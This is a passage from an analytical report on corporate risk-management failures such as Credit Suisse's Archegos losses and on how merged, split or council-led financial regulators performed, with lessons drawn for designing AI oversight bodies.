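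In 2019 the bank cut the deposit on new swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%, reasoning that Archegos's bets on falling prices offset its bets on rising ones. By 2020 most of Archegos's swaps were bets on rising prices, but the deposit stayed low. The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so if a $100 position grew to $200, the $7.50 deposit would cover a fall of less than 4%.

In July 2020, Credit Suisse's systems estimated that Archegos could cost the bank $828 million in a severe market crash, more than three times the $250 million limit. The business side asked to measure Archegos against a milder "bad week" instead, and the credit risk staff agreed, but Archegos was still over the limit. The bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), from an inquiry its directors commissioned, describes how a credit analyst warned a supervisor that a salesperson still learning the job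 was running the other risk team.

A new committee of senior managers discussed Archegos in September 2020. The bank had created the committee after losing $214 million on another fund, Malachite, which had earned it $6.9 million. The committee set no deadline and didn't return to Archegos for more than five months. During that time, the credit risk staff lowered Archegos's credit rating while recommending higher limits for it.

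By March 2021 Archegos's swap positions at Credit Suisse were worth about $21 billion. When the committee met again that month, it agreed that Archegos should move to deposits that adjusted as its positions changed. But the extra sum under discussion had shrunk at each step:

| Extra deposit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Needed if the bank's existing rules for Archegos's other account had applied | $3 billion |
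| Proposed to Archegos in February | About $1.3 billion |
| Committee's fallback if Archegos did not cooperate | $250 million |
| Collected under the proposal or the fallback | Nothing |

Credit Suisse could have raised the deposit it required from Archegos at three days' notice, but managers were afraid of losing the client. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank instead paid Archegos $2.4 billion that Archegos was entitled to withdraw. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March. Archegos defaulted two days later, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

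Distance made matters worse because staff in New York managed the trades while British subsidiaries carried most of the risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulator, found in its *Final Notice* (2023) that credit staff in London had doubts about a temporary increase in one limit. The senior risk managers responsible for the decision were never told about those doubts and approved the increase the same day. The new limit was only $100 million below the one for clearing houses and governments with the highest credit rating.

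The Federal Reserve had also repeatedly tried to warn the bank, according to Fitzgerald's *UBS to pay nearly $400m for Credit Suisse misconduct* (2023). UBS paid the American and British fines, about $387 million in total, because it had taken over Credit Suisse by then. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, closed its case against the bank and opened one against a former manager (*Archegos*, 2023). After the losses, Credit Suisse had dismissed staff in both the business and the risk function, set minimum deposits and put strict deadlines on clients who exceeded their limits.

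### Three kinds of failure

At these companies, the centre sometimes could not see the problem, sometimes saw it but did not understand it, and sometimes understood it but did not act. "The centre" here includes senior executives, the board, central risk staff and, for AIG, the group's supervisor.

| Company | Could not see | Saw but did not understand | Understood but did not act |
|---|---|---|---|
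| AIG | Executives didn't know the terms of the swaps | The OTS never fully assessed the swaps | |
| General Electric | | Possibly, if leaders trusted the lower forecasts | Possibly, if they knew the forecasts were doubtful |
| JPMorgan | The office told senior managers too little | Reviewers approved a faulty model | |
| Wells Fargo | The board didn't get the dismissal figures | Central risk staff thought 1,000 departures a year was low | The chief risk officer was worried but had no power |
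| Credit Suisse | Top executives heard two days before the default | The committee underrated the danger | Credit risk staff let the breaches continue |

A central AI body would miss a problem if hospitals and schools each dealt with complaints about a model update themselves and never passed them on. It could also misread the evidence it received, for example by treating a model's more frequent agreement with doctors as proof of accuracy. Even if its staff knew that an update was harming pupils, they could fail to act by repeatedly extending the developer's deadline.

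Most of the companies failed in more than one way, so a single remedy would probably not work. If someone had sent Wells Fargo's board the full count of dismissals, the directors would probably have acted sooner, because they had asked for it and were angry about the answer they got. More information would have helped Credit Suisse much less, because its committee already had Archegos's positions. The OTS needed people who understood derivatives. A central AI body with excellent reporting could still fail as the OTS did if nobody on its staff had worked in a hospital or a bank.

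### Failed companies and survivors

All five cases were included because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to which structure is safer. Suppose 200 companies leave risk to their business units, 50 control it centrally, and 2% of each group suffer a disaster. Four of the five disasters would then be at companies that left risk to their units. Someone who studied only the disasters may well blame that structure, although the disaster rate was the same in both groups. The statistical studies of central risk functions at least include companies that did well.

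Hindsight also changes how people judge a company's structure. Wells Fargo's managers thought decentralisation had protected the bank in 2008, and its directors blamed it nine years later, though the structure had hardly changed. At Credit Suisse, Archegos had several times exceeded an agreed limit on one-sided bets since 2017, but it had generally come back under the limit and had never missed a demand for cash. Staff had seen many breaches end harmlessly. The warnings look unmistakable now, but an investigator who starts from the breach that cost $5.5 billion can easily forget the harmless ones.

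The people who write these accounts often have something to protect. Two of the four directors who led the Wells Fargo inquiry, Stephen Sanger and Enrique Hernandez, had dealt with the scandal as lead independent director and head of the risk committee, respectively. They criticised the board, partly for centralising risk staff too late, but Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, thought the inquiry had failed to find the root causes. JPMorgan's task force wrote that its views on Dimon were consistent with Dimon's own, which Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, took as a sign of deference.

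Different investigators can also reach different conclusions from the same facts. Credit Suisse's inquiry concluded that running the trades from New York and recording them in London didn't seem to have stopped anyone from identifying the risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that London's oversight of those trades had been inadequate. Both may be right, since staff can identify a risk that nobody in London controls. According to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, the bank's inquiry also left out an American swap rule that requires a subsidiary's board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports.

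One group of dissenters on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described the majority's work as "more an account of bad events than a focused explanation". Peter Wallison, who dissented separately, saw no evidence that unregulated derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis, as PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reports. However, Wallison was writing about the whole financial system, and AIG's swaps could have ruined the company without causing the wider crisis.

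Some of the evidence is less affected by these problems. Loughlin's question about sales targets and the Credit Suisse analyst's warning were both written before anyone knew the outcome. These messages can't show how often similar warnings are wrong, but they do show that the knowledge existed and how far up the company it went.

A single case can also disprove the claim that a safeguard is always enough. Credit Suisse had independent risk staff, measured limits and a senior committee, and they didn't prevent a disaster. At JPMorgan, central reviewers gave the faulty model a second check and approved it. Neither case shows that these safeguards are useless, because nobody counts the disasters they prevent.

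Archegos allows a fairer comparison, because several banks served it at the same time. The Prudential Regulation Authority estimated that they lost about $10 billion in total, more than half of it at Credit Suisse. Archegos had told Credit Suisse's credit staff that other banks charged it higher deposits and adjusted them as its positions changed. Wells Fargo, which also served Archegos, reported no loss. This is good evidence for larger deposits, but little evidence on whether a central team or the business should set them, because nobody has published a similar account of how the other banks made their decisions.

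### Changing the measure

At three of the companies, people responded to a worrying figure by changing how they calculated it. JPMorgan's office brought in a new model when its value at risk exceeded the limit. Credit Suisse switched to a milder crash scenario and later raised the limit from $250 million to $500 million. GE lowered its forecasts of future claims while current claims were rising. The companies were in different businesses and the investigators worked separately, so the similarity is unlikely to come from how one inquiry described events.

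Changing a risk measure or limit is sometimes justified, because an old model can exaggerate a danger and a limit can be too low. Risk staff at Credit Suisse, for example, had real doubts about one of their measures after the bank changed its method in January 2020. But the people who want a change usually know the most about the measure, so a central reviewer finds it hard to argue with them, and a unit can present a convenient change as a technical correction.

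AI developers will often face the same temptation. Suppose that, a week before its planned release, a new model fails a test for agreeing too readily with users. The product team may argue, perhaps correctly, that the test penalises ordinary politeness and should be replaced. A central reviewer who doesn't know the subject well enough to settle the argument can still require results from both the old test and the new one for several months, and ask whether the team had complained about the old test before the model failed it. At JPMorgan, running the old and new risk models side by side would have shown that the reported risk had halved while the portfolio was growing.

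## Merged and separate financial regulators

No government has merged its regulators of medicines, banking and schools into one AI authority, so the effects of such a merger are unknown. The closest public test is in finance, where many countries have merged their regulators of banks, insurers and securities markets since the 1980s, and Britain later split its merged regulator. These financial regulators worked under their own laws, as sector regulators of AI do, so they are a better comparison than the business units of a company.

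### Three designs

Financial regulators have two main jobs. Prudential supervision checks that a firm can absorb losses and pay what it owes. Conduct regulation checks that the firm deals fairly with customers and markets. Countries have organised these jobs in three main ways.

| Design | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators | Banks, insurers and securities firms each have their own regulator | Spain in 2004 |
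| Single regulator | One body supervises all three, often for both soundness and conduct | Britain before 2013 |
| Twin peaks | One body watches soundness in all three sectors, another watches conduct | Australia since 1998 |

*Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (2006), by the International Monetary Fund economists Čihák and Podpiera, counted 29 countries and territories with a single prudential supervisor at the end of 2004, about a third of its list. Another 41% still had a separate regulator for each sector. The single-supervisor group includes twin peaks systems, where one agency oversees the soundness of all three sectors. *Reforming financial supervision and the role of central banks* (Masciandaro and Quintyn, 2009) found more variety in supervisory designs than ever before.

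The main reason for merging regulators was the growth of conglomerates, which rose from 42% to 60% of the world's 500 largest financial institutions between 1995 and 2000. A conglomerate could place a product in whichever part of the group faced the lightest rules. A single regulator could prevent this and assess the risk of the whole group, and it would have no other agency to blame if something went wrong.

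Opponents of a single financial regulator worried that it would have too many goals and grow too large for its managers to understand. They also warned that if the same body supervises banks and insurers, an insurer's creditors may expect the rescue that bank depositors usually get. A single AI authority could create a similar false impression, for example if people assumed that a wellness chatbot had passed checks as strict as those for a medical device.

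### Britain's single regulator

After 1997, Britain replaced ten financial supervisors with one, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The law gave it four objectives: confidence in the financial system, public understanding of it, consumer protection and less financial crime. Financial stability became a separate objective only in 2010. The FSA shared responsibility for stability with the Treasury and the Bank of England under an agreement called the tripartite arrangement.

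In September 2007 savers rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied heavily on borrowing in financial markets. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* (2008) held the bank's directors mainly responsible but concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty.

The FSA's auditors found that the department mainly responsible for insurance companies had supervised Northern Rock until June 2006. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that the bank then went to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group. It joined other deposit-takers in February 2007, when its risky business model was already well established. Supervisors held no regular review meetings with the bank in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007 before the crisis, five of those seven on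 a single day. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same months of 2007.

The auditors considered this an extreme case, not the FSA's normal practice. The FSA's announcement, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, adds that proper supervision might not have changed the outcome.

HBOS, a much larger bank, needed emergency funding from the Bank of England in October 2008. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), places ultimate responsibility on the bank's board. But the FSA had known for years about several of the dangers, including the bank's property loans and its reliance on market funding, and had not pressed hard enough for changes. The team supervising HBOS changed managers three times.

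The FSA also trusted HBOS's central risk function to find and fix problems. Three people had led that function in three years, and none was a risk specialist, according to the full inquiry report published by the Bank of England. One of the three described the role as having influence rather than authority.

The full report also counts what reached the FSA's board between January 2006 and July 2007:

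| Source of the items | Total | Related to the soundness of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Major topics in board meetings | 61 | 1 |
| Chief executive's reports | 110 | 1 |
| Reports by the head of retail markets | 229 | 5 |

Three of those last five items concerned European rules, and two concerned takeover bids. The board spent much of its time on past scandals and on a programme called Treating Customers Fairly. Its members could have asked about the banks' finances, but they mostly discussed what the executives presented to them.

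### How much the merger was to blame

The neglect of banks' soundness is the fault most clearly connected with the merger. The same supervisors handled soundness and conduct, so attention to one left less time for the other. Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, wrote in its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) that holding both duties risked letting attention drift from soundness in calm periods. Conduct problems can be noticed sooner because customers who have bought bad pensions complain at once, while a bank short of safe funding can look healthy for years.

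The merger also allowed an insurance department to supervise a mortgage bank, but did not require this. That arrangement, the number of meetings and the turnover of staff resulted from management decisions, and the FSA began adding staff and specialists in 2008, five years before the split.

Political pressure for light supervision was probably more important. In 2005 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "Not just a light touch but a limited touch". A month later the FSA's chairman assured the prime minister that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources that American regulators applied to banks of similar size. Executives told supervisors not to become "shadow directors" by interfering in a bank's strategy. The HBOS inquiry thought that the FSA's leaders were very unlikely to have proposed much stricter supervision before the crisis, and that banks would have complained loudly if they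 had.

Separate regulators could have faced the same pressure. They would also have applied the same international capital rules, which Turner called severely deficient. The United States had many separate regulators, and AIG's supervisor still failed to understand AIG's swaps.

One serious fault came from dividing responsibility between authorities. The Bank of England was responsible for financial stability but had few tools to protect it, while the FSA had the tools but concentrated on other goals. In 2011 the Treasury called this "underlap", meaning that nobody had the job of connecting trouble at individual firms with danger to the whole system. The NAO's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* reports that in 2004 all three authorities had spotted gaps in their plans for handling a failing bank but did not treat closing them as a priority.

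| Fault | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Little attention to banks' soundness | One body with two competing duties, made worse by complacency |
| Insurance staff supervising Northern Rock | Poor management of a merged organisation |
| Too few experienced supervisors | Budgets and staffing |
| Reluctance to challenge banks | Political pressure and the FSA's own philosophy |
| Nobody connecting firms with the wider system | Division between the FSA, Bank and Treasury |

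The merger also failed to deliver one of its main promised benefits. The FSA had teams for each sector, including banking, that were supposed to notice trends across many firms. Their insights did not reach the supervisors of individual banks effectively, even though they all worked for the same organisation. A central AI body that employed both medical and financial experts would still need to make sure they talked to each other.

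### Splitting by goal

In April 2013 the PRA took over the soundness of banks, insurers and major investment firms, and the FCA took over conduct. A committee at the Bank of England now watches risks to the whole financial system. *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, Mark Hoban MP* had argued in 2011 that dividing responsibility for systemic risk among three institutions meant that no one took it. It also noted that the FSA's work ranged from the soundness of the largest banks to the conduct of some 25,000 intermediaries. As a minister, Hoban had a political interest in blaming the previous government's design, but the inquiries support much of the criticism.

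The British government divided the work by goal rather than returning to one regulator for each sector. The PRA supervises the soundness of both banks and insurers, so the merger across sectors largely survived. The British case is therefore weak evidence for sector regulators and better evidence against making one board divide its attention between two goals.

Turner expected a regulator with no conduct duties to keep monitoring banks' soundness even when nearly everyone thought the risk was low. That is plausible, but tougher international rules and larger supervisory teams were introduced around the same time, so later improvements can't all be attributed to the split.

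The split had its own drawbacks, and the FSA's *Annual Report 2012/13* warned of considerable risks to its work during the handover. Australia had similar trouble when it merged its prudential supervisors in 1998. A 2002 review, described by Čihák and Podpiera, found that experienced people left and new recruits had to supervise several kinds of firm before they had learned about any of them. The quality of supervision fell for a time. Merging AI regulators could be even riskier if the few people who can test models left for better-paid jobs at developers.

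### Comparisons between countries

Economists have compared many countries because a single one can't show which design usually works better. Čihák and Podpiera measured the quality of banking supervision in 65 countries, 12 of which had a single prudential supervisor. Assessors had graded each country, mostly between 2000 and 2002, from 1 (non-compliant) to 4 (compliant) on 30 items from the international standards for banking supervision. The grades add up to a score between 30 and 120.

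| Adjustment | Lead of countries with a single supervisor |
|---|---|
| None | 14 points |
| Quality of regulation in general | 8 points |
| National income per person | 5 points, possibly by chance |

Rich countries tended to have both better supervision and a single supervisor, so comparing average scores can mislead. In an invented example, every rich country scores 100 and every poor one 80, whether or not it has a single supervisor. If 8 of the 12 countries with a single supervisor are rich, compared with 15 of the other 53, the first group will average nearly 8 points more, even though having a single supervisor makes no difference to any country's score.

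Čihák and Podpiera compared four aspects of banking, insurance and securities supervision in 36 countries. After adjusting for income, countries with a single supervisor scored higher in all 12 comparisons, but only four of the differences were statistically significant, three of them at a lenient threshold. All four were in insurance or securities. Standards were also more even across the three sectors in these countries. This fits the idea that merging supervisors raises standards in weaker sectors towards those in banking without improving banking supervision itself.

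The merged agencies did not save much on staff. In 14 countries that merged their supervisors between 1998 and 2002, supervisory staff grew by 16% between 1996 and 2003, compared with 23% across all 61 countries with data. The difference could easily be due to chance. Some merged agencies had taken on new duties, and the figures leave out support staff, where savings are most likely.

Compliance with standards is also an uncertain measure of safety, because the standards of the time left banks with far too little capital. A regulator's good reputation was no more reliable. In April 2007, five months before the run on Northern Rock began, Britain's National Audit Office found that other regulators increasingly saw the FSA's approach as "a model to follow", according to the report published by the Bank of England.

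Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), in *The economic crisis*, compared 102 countries and found that economies with more concentrated financial supervision were less resilient during the crisis in 2008 and 2009. They measured concentration with a Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each agency's share of the work. A single agency scores 1, and three agencies with equal shares score about 0.33.

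However, countries whose supervisors were more independent and accountable were also less resilient. Todesco's *Financial Supervision and Central Banking*, which summarises a 2011 version of the study, reports the same for countries with better public governance and fewer restrictions on finance. Countries with modern, open financial systems may have adopted all these reforms and also been more exposed to the crisis, which is a more likely explanation than accountability making economies fragile. Masciandaro and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet identified which supervisory designs protect the wider economy.

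Later work suggests that the content of supervision matters. Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro (2013), in *Good Bye Light Touch?*, found a robust link between light bank regulation and unstable economies, though they think it partly reflects broader differences in countries' institutions. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, gives theoretical reasons to combine supervision with monetary policy, including a better flow of information. But neither of the large comparisons found that central bank involvement made a significant difference.

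Two further problems affect all these comparisons. First, governments rarely choose a design at random. They often reorganise supervision after a crisis or because other countries have done so, and a country that has just had a crisis differs from one that hasn't. Sweden, for example, created its single supervisor in 1991, during a banking crisis that had begun the year before. Second, the labels "merged" and "separate" are crude. Čihák and Podpiera acknowledge that some agencies may have merged only on paper, while some separate regulators cooperate well.

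Together, the studies modestly support the claim that merging regulators makes standards more consistent, but they give no good reason to expect fewer crises under either design.

### A council above separate regulators

After 2008 the United States mostly kept its separate financial regulators and put a council above them. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to look for dangers to the whole financial system. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and other federal regulators, as well as an independent insurance expert. State regulators attend without a vote.

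The council can recommend that a regulator adopt stricter rules for a risky activity, but it can't write the rules itself. The regulator must then adopt those rules or similar ones, or explain in writing within 90 days why it won't. The council can also suggest how to settle a dispute over which agency is responsible, but the agencies don't have to accept the suggestion. Its strongest power over another regulator is to set aside, by a two-thirds vote, a consumer-protection rule that would endanger the banking or financial system.

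An early test of this softer power involved money market funds, which many investors treat like bank accounts and which had suffered a run in 2008. In August 2012 the SEC's chair dropped a plan for stricter rules because three of the five commissioners opposed it. The council published draft recommendations in November, and the SEC adopted its own reforms in 2014. The council's pressure probably helped, but the SEC's membership had also changed by then.

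The council has more direct power over companies. By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary, it can place a financial firm that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It did this to AIG, General Electric's finance arm, and the insurers Prudential Financial and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision, partly because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble and had ignored the cost of the extra supervision. The council had released the other three by the end of 2018.

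A similar AI council could require a health regulator to answer a warning about a model within 90 days, which would be better than a warning the regulator could ignore. The council still couldn't make the health and education regulators agree on whether a developer should withdraw an update. If the council tried to place a developer under central supervision, a court might ask for evidence that harm was likely, and such evidence is scarce for a new model.

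### What carries over to AI

Losses in banking, insurance and securities can all be expressed in money. A supervisor can ask how much a bank or an insurer could lose and require each to hold enough capital to cover that loss. Harms in medicine, policing and schooling have no common measure, so a body responsible for all three would have to decide which deserved more of its time.

The FSA had trouble dividing its attention even within finance. An AI authority with a much wider remit could neglect a field for longer before anyone noticed, because no single figure would measure the damage. It might deal with many complaints about chatbots while neglecting rare but catastrophic dangers in the models, much as the FSA dealt with mis-selling while banks ran short of safe funding. If security officials ran it, it could focus on those dangers and neglect the complaints.

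Dividing the work by goal would reduce this problem. One body could concentrate on severe dangers from the models themselves, as the proposed standards body modelled on FINRA would, while others oversaw how patients, borrowers and pupils are treated. This division would also have gaps. The FCA, for instance, has a clear conduct goal but regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit.

The case for merging sector regulators is also weaker for AI than for finance. Banks and insurers sell competing products, so uneven rules can send business to the less regulated firm. Hospitals and schools hardly compete, and a developer can't avoid medical rules by labelling a diagnostic tool as educational software. AI products in different sectors do share an underlying model, which is a reason to oversee the model centrally but a much weaker reason to merge the regulators of its uses.

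The gap between the responsibilities of the FSA and the Bank of England is perhaps the closest parallel. An AI office that collected incident reports from every sector but couldn't make a developer withdraw an update would resemble the Bank before 2007, which was responsible for the whole financial system but had few tools. The law would have to specify who must look for links between faults in different sectors, and what they can order when they find them.
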